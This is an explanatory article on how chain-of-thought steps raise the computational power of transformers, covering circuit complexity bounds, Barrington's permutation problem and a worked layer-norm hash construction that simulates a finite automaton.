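# How much computational power chain-of-thought steps add to transformers

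## Transformers, intermediate steps and the complexity classes used to measure them

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a text and produces the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A model can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out some working, called a chain of thought, and read that back together with the question before answering. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, a team at Google showed in 2022 that asking for step-by-step solutions let language models solve problems that had seemed too hard for them, and the technique spread while researchers were still struggling to explain why it worked.

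Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them, provides part of an explanation. It can be used to determine mathematically how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

### One forward pass, and what a written token adds

A forward pass runs the network once over the text so far and produces one new token. In the embedding step, the network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which transforms each position's vector separately.

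An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. Position i's score for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. A weighting function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, position i can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into the next token.

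A transformer's number of layers does not depend on its input. A 50-layer network performs 50 rounds of attention and feedforward computation whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. The longer text gets more computation in total, but the extra work is done in parallel across positions, so the longest chain of operations that each depend on the previous result stays the same length. This parallelism made transformers cheap to train at scale.

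Appending a token and running the network again lengthens that chain. What the last layer computed in the first pass can then enter the first layer of the second pass, but only as that token, a single symbol from a finite vocabulary. With t such tokens, the chain can grow to roughly 50 × (t + 1) rounds.

### Recognising a language in t(n) steps

The theorems concern yes-or-no problems, stated in terms of languages. A language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. Parity, for example, is the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A device recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. The strings may be of any length, and a single transformer with fixed weights has to handle them all. Real models have a maximum text length, but imposing one here would make every language finite. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill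 and colleagues, 2023) points out that many of the distinctions between classes of languages would then disappear.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the written steps as follows. Let f be the function that takes a text to the transformer's next token. There is no sampling here: the same text always gives the same token. The k-step extension of f is the text after k tokens:

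f^0(x) = x, and f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x)),

where the dot means "followed by". Take parity, and suppose the transformer writes the running parity of the input, o for odd and e for even, one letter per input bit. On the input 1011 the successive texts are 1011o, 1011oo, 1011ooe and 1011ooeo, after which the network answers "accept". To write the third letter it needs only the second letter and the third bit. Without the letters, a single pass has to get from the bits to the answer.

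Each token between the input and the answer is an intermediate step. CoT(t(n)) is the set of languages that some fixed transformer recognises with t(n) intermediate steps on inputs of length n. (Some papers also count the answer as a step, but this changes the total by only one and doesn't affect anything below.) The growth rate of t(n) matters more than the exact number of steps. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about 10, a linear number about 1,000, and a quadratic number about a million. Growth rates ignore constant factors, so 5,000 steps on such an input may still be linear.

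### Three kinds of attention, two kinds of precision

Real transformers use softmax attention, in which a position with score s gets a weight proportional to e^s. Proofs often replace softmax with a form of attention that is easier to reason about. Suppose three positions have scores 2, 2 and 0, and hold the values 1, 0 and 1.

- Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the average comes to 0.53. Every position counts for something, however low its score.
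- Saturated attention, or average hard attention, splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the average is 0.5.
- Unique hard attention reads exactly one highest-scoring position. If ties go to the leftmost, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the result is 1.

The last of these cannot average, and so cannot count, which considerably reduces its computational power. Saturated attention can do both, and Strobl and colleagues note an argument in the literature that it realistically approximates how trained transformers behave.

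Precision is the number of bits the network uses to store each number. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold an entire text, and most authors regard that as cheating. Constant precision, which is what hardware provides, is too limited for long texts. If the network keeps eight binary digits after the point, its smallest positive number is 1/256. When attention spreads evenly over 1,000 positions, each weight should be 1/1000, but that rounds to zero, so the average is also zero whatever the values are. With more digits, the same failure occurs in longer texts.

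The usual compromise is log precision, where the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of the text length. Ten bits are enough to represent a weight of about 1/1000, and twenty are enough for a millionth. For an input of length n and t(n) written steps, Merrill and Sabharwal allow c·log(n + t(n)) bits for some constant c, since the steps are also part of the text. This is a mild idealisation at the text lengths used in practice.

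### Automata, Turing machines and circuits

To say how hard a problem is, complexity theorists ask what the simplest machine that solves it looks like.

A finite automaton has finitely many states and reads its input once, left to right. A fixed rule gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol, and the automaton accepts if it ends in one of its designated accepting states. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". On 1011, the automaton starts in "even" and passes through odd, odd, even, odd. The languages that finite automata recognise are called regular languages. In the machine-learning literature, state tracking is the task of working out the final state after a long, arbitrary sequence of updates.

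A Turing machine has finitely many states, like a finite automaton, but it also has unlimited memory in the form of one or more tapes divided into cells. A head on each tape reads a cell, writes to it and moves one cell left or right. To check that a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, the machine can write a mark on a work tape for every 0, erase one for every 1, and accept if the marks run out exactly when the input does. No finite automaton can do this, because the count may exceed its number of states. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm, so they are the standard model for measuring time (the number of moves) and memory (the number of cells used).

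A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops that takes input bits and produces a single output. For example, the circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) uses four gates to compute whether exactly one of x and y is 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is three in this example. Depth is the relevant measure for transformers because a path through a circuit, like a path through a network's layers, is a chain of operations that must happen one after another.

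A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each length. If the circuits can be unrelated to one another, a family can recognise some languages that no algorithm can decide. For example, when membership in an undecidable language depends only on the length of the string, each circuit can have the right answer for its length built in. P/poly, the class of problems solvable by such unrestricted families of polynomial-size circuits, therefore contains some undecidable problems. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that one simple procedure can generate the circuit for any length n. The classes below are uniform unless otherwise stated.

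### The complexity classes

Six classes do most of the work in this subject, and each contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

| Class | What solves its problems | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, whose gates take any number of inputs | does a bit string contain two 1s in a row? |
| TC0 | the same, with majority gates (output 1 if at least half the inputs are 1) | are most of the bits 1? |
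| NC1 | circuits of logarithmic depth, whose gates take at most two inputs | after a long series of shuffles of five objects, is each back in its place? |
| L | Turing machines with logarithmic memory | in a network of two-way roads, can one get from A to B? |
| NL | the same, with lucky guesses allowed | the same question with one-way roads |
| P | Turing machines running in polynomial time | given facts and rules of the form "if a and b, then c", does a certain conclusion follow? |

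Parity belongs to TC0, since majority gates can count the 1s. The shuffling problem is a regular language, because a finite automaton can solve it with one state for each of the 120 arrangements of five objects, but nobody has found a way to solve it in constant depth. For one-way roads, a machine that makes lucky guesses moves from junction to junction, stores only the number of its current junction, and accepts if some series of guesses leads to B. With a million junctions, that number takes 20 bits, so logarithmic memory is enough. NL lies inside P because a machine with c·log n bits of memory has only polynomially many configurations, few enough to search one by one.

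The last four problems in the table are complete for their classes, meaning that each belongs to its class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a much simpler computation. So if a TC0 circuit family could solve the shuffling problem, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Majority is provably outside AC0, so AC0 is smaller than TC0 and every class above it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even the equality of TC0 and P remains open, although hardly anyone believes they are equal. The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 have not changed this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result that L = RL = BPL, which means that coin tosses add no computational power to logarithmic memory, but this separates none of the six classes. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic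 counterpart of P ≠ NP, came in November. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the field's most important result of the year so far, but saw no technique in it for separating the traditional classes.

Many statements about what transformers cannot do are therefore conditional. "A transformer without intermediate steps cannot track the five shuffled objects" is short for "cannot, unless TC0 = NC1". Most complexity theorists strongly believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

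### Expressivity, learnability and the two directions of proof

Expressivity is what a network of a given type can compute with some setting of its weights. Learnability is whether training finds such a setting with feasible amounts of data and compute. The theorems are about expressivity, so the mathematician can choose the weights directly, as if programming a computer.

Transformers can fail to learn a problem even when some weights solve it, and parity is an example. A survey by Strobl and colleagues cites Chiang and Cholak (2022), who gave weights with which a softmax transformer recognises parity without intermediate steps. The survey also cites experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. If no weights solve a problem, however, training cannot produce a transformer that does.

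Proofs also come in two directions. A construction describes the weights of a transformer that solves a problem, while an upper bound on power shows that transformers with a given number of steps can solve only problems in some class. Much of the literature calls a construction a "lower bound", which is easily confused with a step lower bound, a proof that some problem needs at least so many intermediate steps. A construction that relies on a feature real models lack may not carry over to them, whereas an upper bound that holds for a generously idealised transformer also covers the weaker real one. However, an upper bound rules out only a perfect solution on all inputs. As the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine, "There might be special cases of the problem that it could handle just fine."

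### The main results

Merrill and Sabharwal sandwich CoT(t(n)) between standard classes. Write TIME(t(n)) for the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of moves proportional to t(n), and SPACE(s(n)) for those it solves with memory proportional to s(n). Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

and everything in CoT(t(n)) also takes a Turing machine at most about t(n)² + n² moves, up to logarithmic factors. The linear and polynomial rows of the table follow from these inclusions. The bounds in the first two rows are as Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise them. All four rows assume log precision.

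| Intermediate steps | Transformers can solve | Transformers cannot go beyond |
|---|---|---|
| none | majority, among others | TC0 |
| logarithmic | no problem known to benefit | TC0 |
| linear | every regular language, and every problem a Turing machine solves in linear time | memory proportional to n, and time n² up to logarithmic factors |
| polynomial | every problem in P | P |

For logarithmically many steps, Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only the looser bound L, and they said they knew of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the tighter bound partly to Li and colleagues (2024). With constant precision, the class in the first two rows changes from TC0 to the smaller class AC0.

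Linear length is the first at which written steps add an ability that a single pass lacks, if TC0 ≠ NC1, because the regular languages include the shuffling problem. At polynomial length, the class is exactly P without that assumption, because the construction matches the upper bound. The constructions in the last two rows require saturated attention and two small changes to the standard architecture. One stops a position from attending to itself, and the other lets a layer normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole.

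A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. A quadratic number of steps on a 1,000-token input is a million forward passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is likely to be intractable in practice.

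## What a transformer can compute without intermediate steps

### From layers to circuits

A single forward pass of a transformer with log precision can be computed in TC0. The usual proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, is to fix an input length n, build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, join these circuits together, and repeat for every layer.

Most operations in a layer take a fixed number of log-precision numbers as input, so they depend on only c·log n bits for some constant c. A circuit can implement any such operation as a lookup table. For each output bit, it has one AND gate for each input pattern that makes the bit 1, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. There are at most 2^(c·log n) = n^c patterns, so the table has polynomial size, and its depth is the same small constant for every operation. Multiplying a query by a key, raising e to the power of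 a score and applying the feedforward block all work this way. The circuit performs these operations in parallel for all positions or pairs of positions.

The weighted average in attention sums as many as *n* numbers, which together have far too many bits for a lookup table. Majority gates can instead count how many of the numbers have a 1 in each binary place, and a constant number of further levels turns these counts into a total. If each transformer layer needs at most *a* levels of gates, then *L* layers need at most *a*·*L*. Neither *a* nor *L* depends on *n*, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

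This argument covers both softmax and saturated attention. The upper bound cannot, in general, be tightened to a class smaller than TC0, because *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may have polynomially many entries and each input length may have its own network.

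Li and colleagues also point out a weakness in the earlier proofs, which assume that each sum is computed exactly and rounded once at the end. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an example from *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026), where numbers are rounded to three significant binary digits, (1 + 4) + 5 comes to 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) comes to 8, because 9 rounds to 8 after each addition. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 limit still holds with this kind of rounding for fixed-point numbers. They left the question open for log-precision floating-point numbers, which also store an exponent.

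### Constant precision and AC0

With constant precision, the limit drops to AC0 because of rounding. Only finitely many numbers can be represented, so a running total behaves like a finite automaton whose states are the possible totals. Li and colleagues observe that this automaton preserves order, meaning that if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded.

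Repeating the same input can't make an order-preserving automaton cycle among different states. If adding a block of numbers took the total from 3 to 5, and adding it again took the total from 5 back to 3, the smaller starting total would end up above the larger one, which order preservation forbids. The parity automaton does have such a cycle, because every 1 swaps its two states. By a classical theorem, automata without these cycles have AC0 circuits, so a circuit for attention no longer needs majority gates.

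Parity is provably outside AC0, so no unproved assumption is needed to show that a constant-precision transformer without intermediate steps fails on parity at some input length. The length at which it first fails depends on the network and its number format. With more precision, there are weights that solve parity.

AC0 is only an upper bound, and some transformers can compute much less. Ahvonen and colleagues report a result by Li and Cotterell that floating-point decoder-only transformers without position vectors recognise exactly the languages of automata that never return to a state once they have left it. Such an automaton can check whether an a comes somewhere before a b, but not whether a bit string contains two 1s in a row, because it would have to return to its starting state when a 0 follows a lone 1.

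### Permutations of five objects

The standard hard problem for log-precision transformers is the shuffling problem on sequences of permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is NC1-complete. His proof converts any circuit of logarithmic depth into a sequence of shuffles, each depending on at most one input bit.

For every gate, Barrington builds a sequence of shuffles that changes nothing if the gate outputs 0 and moves all five objects round in a cycle if it outputs 1. If the two inputs of an AND gate have sequences A and B, the gate's sequence is A, B, A undone, then B undone. If either A or B changes nothing, the other is cancelled by its own undoing. If both move the objects, the four parts combine into another cycle through all five, given a suitable choice of cycles for A and B. A NOT gate needs one extra fixed shuffle. Each level of the circuit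 makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log n needs roughly n^(2c) shuffles, which is polynomial in n.

The trick fails with four or fewer objects, because nesting such sequences deeply enough always returns every object to its starting position. TC0 circuits can solve those cases.

Constant-depth threshold circuits can also solve parity and modular addition. To add n digits modulo 7, a circuit can compute the ordinary total the same way it computes a sum inside attention. If the digits run from 0 to 6, the total is at most 6n, so it has about log n bits, and a lookup table gives the remainder. No comparable method is known for tracking a sequence of shuffles of five objects, because the effect of each shuffle depends on where the earlier ones left the objects.

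Two problems are harder still for a single pass: directed graph connectivity, the NL-complete question about one-way roads, and the P-complete problem of deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution in which no unknown is negative. (Without the restriction on negative values, circuits of depth (log n)² are enough, and nobody has shown the problem to be P-complete.) If a fixed transformer could solve the graph problem at every size in one pass, TC0 would equal NL, and if one could solve the equations, TC0 would equal P. Either equality would also make TC0 equal to NC1, because NC1 contains TC0 and is contained in both NL and P. The impossibility claim for the equations is therefore the safest of the three, since it could still hold even if TC0 = NC1.

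### The separations are still unproved

As of 5 December 2026, TC0 versus NC1 and L versus P are both still open. OpenAI's matrix-multiplication paper of 24 November contains an AI-generated proof of a lower bound for testing whether all the items on a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked step that extends the bound to ordinary Boolean circuits, showing that circuits for this test must grow faster than the length of the list. The bound still allows circuits of polynomial size, whereas separating TC0 from NC1 would require ruling out every polynomial-size, constant-depth family for the permutation problem.

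Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that the field has no good approaches to P versus NP.

The permutation result assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1, which is unproved, and such assumptions can fail. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from that hypothesis (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. The refutation doesn't affect TC0 or NC1. If those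 two classes turned out to be equal, the permutation result would no longer hold, but the TC0 upper bound and the parity result for constant precision still would.

### A limit that needs no assumption

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved a limit for multi-layer decoder-only transformers that doesn't rely on any unproven assumption. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already proved a limit of this type for a single layer, which cannot compose two functions whose domain is larger than the layer's number of parameters.

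Their task is to apply L functions in turn. The prompt contains a table for each function, a starting value s and a query w_1, …, w_(L−1). The transformer has to compute

i_1 = f_1(s), i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), …, i_L = f_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)),

and output i_L. The tables come in reverse order, with f_L at the very beginning, and the query comes last. Let H be the number of attention heads (attention computations that run side by side in a layer), d the dimension of each head, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the prompt. The theorem states that, for L up to roughly log log n, no decoder-only transformer with L layers solves the task if

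H·d·p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

One more layer, for a total of L + 1, is enough to compute the composition, using a number of parameters polynomial in log n. In the first layer, the position that holds s looks up f_1(s). In the second, the last position retrieves that value, and in each later layer it looks up the next function's value. A one-layer transformer can also compute the composition if it writes down the intermediate values.

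The order of the prompt makes the task hard. The positions that hold f_L cannot attend to anything after them, so their computation can't depend on which entry the answer will require. They also can't pass on the whole table, because each attention layer carries only about H·d·p bits per position. Chen and colleagues treat the layers as rounds of messages between players who each hold one part of the prompt. They show, round by round, that many different versions of the remaining tables produce the same messages. After L rounds, the last player has received identical messages for tables that require different answers.

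The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may sound. With one layer, the condition is H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16). A network with H·d·p of 10,000, which is small by current standards, would meet it only on prompts of at least 10^64 tokens. With two layers, the prompt would need at least 10^1024 tokens. The result is valuable because it proves outright a gap between depth L and depth L + 1, and an advantage for written steps.

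The bound also has no bearing on whether TC0 equals NC1, because for any fixed L a constant-depth circuit can solve the task by looking up one table after another. The proof relies on the restriction that no position can attend to later ones. For transformers without that restriction, Chen and colleagues show that a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. Proving an equally strong bound for these transformers would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

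### Shortcuts and logarithmic depth

The impossibility argument for permutations applies to a single network with a fixed number of layers that must handle inputs of every length. It no longer applies if the number of layers grows slowly with input length.

Any grouping of the shuffles gives the same result, so they don't have to be combined one at a time from the left. Suppose each position starts with its own shuffle. In the first layer, it attends to the position just before it and combines the two shuffles. In the second, it attends two positions back and combines its pair with the pair there, so it covers four shuffles. After k layers, every position covers the last 2^k shuffles, or all of them if there are fewer. Ten layers are enough for 1,000 shuffles and twenty for a million.

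The same method works for any finite automaton. Each input symbol acts as a function from states to states, a finite automaton has only finitely many such functions, and combining two of them is a table lookup. Transformers whose depth grows with log n can therefore recognise every regular language without intermediate steps. Simulating these transformers layer by layer gives circuits of logarithmic depth with majority gates, a class called TC1. This class contains NL, so the argument against solving graph connectivity also no longer applies. The argument still holds for the linear equations unless TC1 = P.

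*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls parallel solutions of this kind shortcuts. For some automata, a shortcut needs only a constant number of layers, which Li and colleagues credit Liu's team with showing for modular addition. Even for shuffles of five objects, a fixed network can use the doubling method on sequences up to a maximum length. With one doubling per layer and enough precision to find the right positions, 50 layers would cover more than 10^15 shuffles, far more than fit in any model's context. So TC0 ≠ NC1 would not by itself explain why a deep model fails on a sequence of thirty shuffles.

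Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both kinds of problem, separately for each input length and with fresh random examples throughout. Without written steps, accuracy on five-object permutations mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. They also trained the networks to predict the partial result at every position, without letting them read those results back. Shallow transformers then added modulo 7 well at moderate lengths but still failed on the permutations, which fits the theory's division between the two problems. But at any one length, a deep enough network has weights that solve the permutation problem, so the failures must come from too few layers or from training that didn't find those weights, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

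## Linear steps: simulating a finite automaton

A transformer with chain of thought can simulate any finite automaton, writing one token per transition. Merrill and Sabharwal prove (Theorem 1) that for every regular language, some fixed transformer decides whether a string x belongs to the language after |x| + 1 intermediate steps, where |x| is the length of x. The tokens it writes are the automaton's states, in order, starting with the initial state.

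One version of the shuffling problem is small enough to work through by hand. Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. The input is a string of moves. The move s swaps the first two cups, and r shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup moving to the front. A string belongs to the language if it brings the ball back to first place. The automaton needs only five states, c1 to c5, one for each place the ball can be in.

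Following one ball is still as hard as following all five objects. Barrington's conversion ends in a shuffle that either changes nothing or moves all five, so following one ball is enough to tell which happened. Combinations of the moves s and r also produce all 120 shuffles.

On the input srsrrr, the first s takes the ball from place 1 to place 2, and the first r takes it to place 3. The second s leaves it there, and the last three moves take it to 4, 5 and back to 1. The transformer should therefore write c1 c2 c3 c3 c4 c5 c1 and then "accept".

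### Fetching the right symbol

To write the next state, a forward pass needs the previous state, the next unread input symbol and the transition rule. The previous state is the last token written, which the pass receives as its current input. A finite automaton has no other memory, so this token holds all the information it keeps about the symbols already read. The transition rule is a finite table, which the feedforward block can store.

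The input symbol is harder to get. Let a start token occupy position 0, so that the input fills positions 1 to n and the written states begin at position n + 1. The pass at position i = n + m has the state q_(m−1) as its current token and must output q_m, so it needs the input symbol at position m = i − n. That symbol is n positions back, but n varies with the input, so the weights can't encode the distance as a constant.

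Attention can find the symbol if position i has a query that represents m, each input position j has a key that represents j, and the score is highest when the two numbers are equal. Giving every number its own coordinate makes a match score 1 and anything else score 0, but the vectors then need as many coordinates as the longest text has tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with several others. Nearly perpendicular vectors need only about log N coordinates for texts of up to N tokens, but that number still grows with N. A third method needs only a few coordinates and uses the score 2mj − j², which is highest at j = m. However, it requires the position vectors to contain j and j², which grow without limit. If the position vectors are bounded, everything a transformer computes from them is bounded too.

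Attention can easily compute averages. If a head spreads its weight evenly over i tokens, one of which has the value 1 and the rest 0, the result is 1/i. The model can therefore represent positions as fractions, using 1/j for input position j and 1/(i−n) for a token it has written at position i. Multiplying two such fractions doesn't test whether they are equal. For a query of 1/3 and keys of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the scores are 1/3, 1/6, 1/9 and 1/12. The first key is the largest, so the head would pick the first symbol whatever the query was.

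### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It relies on layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales vectors inside a transformer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by its length:

layer_norm(v) = v′/‖v′‖, where v′ = v − mean(v).

For two numbers x and y that are not both zero, the hash is

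φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

The two negative copies make the mean zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The squared length of the vector is 2x² + 2y², which gives

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y)/√(2x² + 2y²).

Let φ_x stand for φ(x, 1). The construction uses two properties of the hash.

The function φ is scale-invariant, meaning that φ(cx, cy) = φ(x, y) for any c > 0. Multiplying x and y by c multiplies both the numerator and the square root by c, and the factors cancel. Setting c = 1/i gives φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ_x, so two positions that hold the same count x over different denominators get the same vector. When x = i, this becomes φ(1, 1/i) = φ_i, so a position that holds only the fraction 1/i can produce a vector that represents i without handling a large number.

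**Equality test.** For any real numbers q and k, φ_q·φ_k = 1 exactly when q = k. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry gives

φ_q·φ_k = (2qk + 2)/√((2q² + 2)(2k² + 2)) = (qk + 1)/√((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

If q = k, this is (q² + 1)/(q² + 1) = 1. For the other direction, expanding the brackets shows that

(q² + 1)(k² + 1) − (qk + 1)² = q² + k² − 2qk = (q − k)².

If the dot product is 1, the left-hand side is zero, so q = k. The right-hand side is never negative, so no pair can score above 1.

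Geometrically, this holds because φ_k encodes only the direction of the point (k, 1) from the origin. Different values of k give different directions, and the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between those directions.

For q = k = 3, the score is 10/√(10 × 10) = 1. The near miss k = 2 scores 7/√(10 × 5) ≈ 0.990, and k = 4 scores 13/√(10 × 17) ≈ 0.997. Near misses score closer to 1 as the numbers grow. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that neighbouring numbers i and i − 1 score at most 1 − 1/(2i⁴), and at i = 1,000 the gap from 1 is about 5 × 10^−13. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) state in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that any two different whole numbers between 0 and T score at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²) below a match. Saturated attention ignores every score below the maximum, so any gap is sufficient if the network has the precision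 to represent it.

### The construction

The transformer first computes the fractions 1/j and 1/m. One attention head attends equally to all earlier positions, where the start token has value 1 and every other token has value 0. Input position j has j earlier positions, so the head outputs 1/j there. A second head does the same over only the start token and the states already written. At position n + m there are m of these tokens, so this head outputs 1/m.

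The network needs no other information about position, so the theorem holds with or without position vectors. It also holds without the start token if the network can tell which position comes first. The theorem still holds if a position may attend to itself, as in standard transformers. Both averages then include one more token, so the fractions become 1/(j + 1) and 1/(m + 1), which are still equal if and only if j = m.

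Layer normalisation turns the fractions into hashes, and the feedforward block selects the hash of 1/j at input positions and that of 1/m at written ones. It can do this with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a standard ingredient of such blocks. Let p be 1 at written positions and 0 at input positions. For any two numbers a and b between 0 and 1,

ReLU(a + p − 1) + ReLU(b − p)

equals a when p = 1 and b when p = 0. Merrill and Sabharwal's printed formula applies this gate to all four coordinates of the hash, which would turn the two negative ones into zeros. This is easy to repair. The gate can select the two positive coordinates, and the last linear map in the block can add the negative copies.

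(Merrill and Sabharwal put the fraction first and hash it as φ(1/j, 1), whereas the calculation above used φ(1, 1/j). The two vectors have the same entries in a different order, so every score is the same.)

A head in a later layer then retrieves the symbol. Its query at position n + m is φ_m. At input position j, its key is φ_j and its value is the input symbol x_j. At all other positions, its key is the zero vector. The attention score is therefore 1 at j = m, positive but lower at other input positions, and 0 everywhere else, so with saturated attention the head returns exactly x_m.

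The feedforward block now has both q_(m−1) and x_m, each stored as a vector with a 1 in the coordinate for that state or symbol and 0 elsewhere. For every pair of a state q and a symbol a, the block has one unit that computes

ReLU([state is q] + [symbol is a] − 1),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Only the unit for the actual pair outputs 1, and its outgoing weight selects the next state. The cups need ten such units. An automaton that tracks all 120 arrangements and accepts any of the 120 shuffles as a symbol needs 14,400.

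We can prove by induction that every state the transformer writes is correct. The transformer outputs the initial state q_0 at every input position, but only the output at the last one, position n, is added to the text. If q_(m−1) is correct, the pass at position n + m fetches x_m and writes the correct q_m. After n such passes the text ends in q_n, and one more pass outputs "accept" if q_n is an accepting state and "reject" otherwise. The states q_0 to q_n are the n + 1 intermediate steps.

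The published proof omits how the network detects that last pass. The query there is φ_(n+1), which matches no input position, so the head would return the symbol from the closest one, position n, and the network would apply the last move a second time. To prevent this, the head can also return the hash of the position it found, and the network can compare that hash with its query. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes a suitable equality check. The network writes the difference between two numbers into a cell, and normalisation turns any nonzero difference into +1 or −1 and leaves zero unchanged. The feedforward block then outputs 1 for a zero and 0 otherwise. If the check fails, the input has run out and the network should answer.

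The construction uses the same small number of layers for every automaton and input length. Only the vocabulary and the width of the network grow with the automaton. The construction assumes that normalisation can act on selected coordinates, one of the two architectural changes mentioned earlier.

### The cups, token by token

For the input srsrrr, n is 6. The start token is at position 0, the moves are at positions 1 to 6, and the pass at position 6 writes the initial state c1 into position 7. The remaining passes are as follows.

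| Position of the pass | Current token | Fraction 1/(i−n) | Input position found | Symbol fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | c1 | 1 | 1 | s | c2 |
| 8 | c2 | 1/2 | 2 | r | c3 |
| 9 | c3 | 1/3 | 3 | s | c3 |
| 10 | c3 | 1/4 | 4 | r | c4 |
| 11 | c4 | 1/5 | 5 | r | c5 |
| 12 | c5 | 1/6 | 6 | r | c1 |
| 13 | c1 | 1/7 | no exact match | none | accept |

At position 9, the second head averages over the start token and the states at positions 7 and 8. Only the start token has the value 1, so the average is 1/3. Back at position 3, the first head had averaged over positions 0, 1 and 2 and also got 1/3. The two positions therefore have the same hash. The scores of the query at position 9 against the six input positions are

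0.894, 0.990, 1, 0.997, 0.992 and 0.988.

The head puts all its weight on the third and returns s. The unit for the pair (c3, s) outputs 1, and since swapping the first two cups doesn't move a ball under the third cup, the network writes c3 again.

At position 13, the query is φ_7. The best score, at input position 6, is 43/√(50 × 37) ≈ 0.9997. The head returns the symbol r and the hash φ_6, which differs from φ_7, so the equality check fails. Since the current token, c1, is an accepting state, the transformer then outputs "accept". Without the check, it would have applied r once more and written c2.

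### A conditional separation

The cups problem is NC1-complete, and a single pass is limited to TC0, so a transformer cannot solve the problem in a single pass if TC0 ≠ NC1. Together with Theorem 1, this separates transformers with no chain-of-thought steps from those with linearly many, under the same assumption.

Transformers can recognise many regular languages without any chain-of-thought steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, log-precision transformers with saturated attention can recognise exactly the soluble regular languages this way. The automaton of a soluble language can be broken down into memory cells that a symbol can overwrite and counters modulo a prime. One layer is enough for a memory cell and eight for a counter, and the network's depth is the sum over these components. Parity is soluble because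 it needs only a counter modulo 2.

Every automaton with at most four states gives a soluble language, because the permutations of four or fewer objects can always be decomposed in this way. With five states, as in the cups problem, this is not guaranteed. A three-state automaton would have illustrated the construction just as well, but a transformer could in principle have solved its problem in a single pass.

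### Linearly many steps are enough, but are they necessary?

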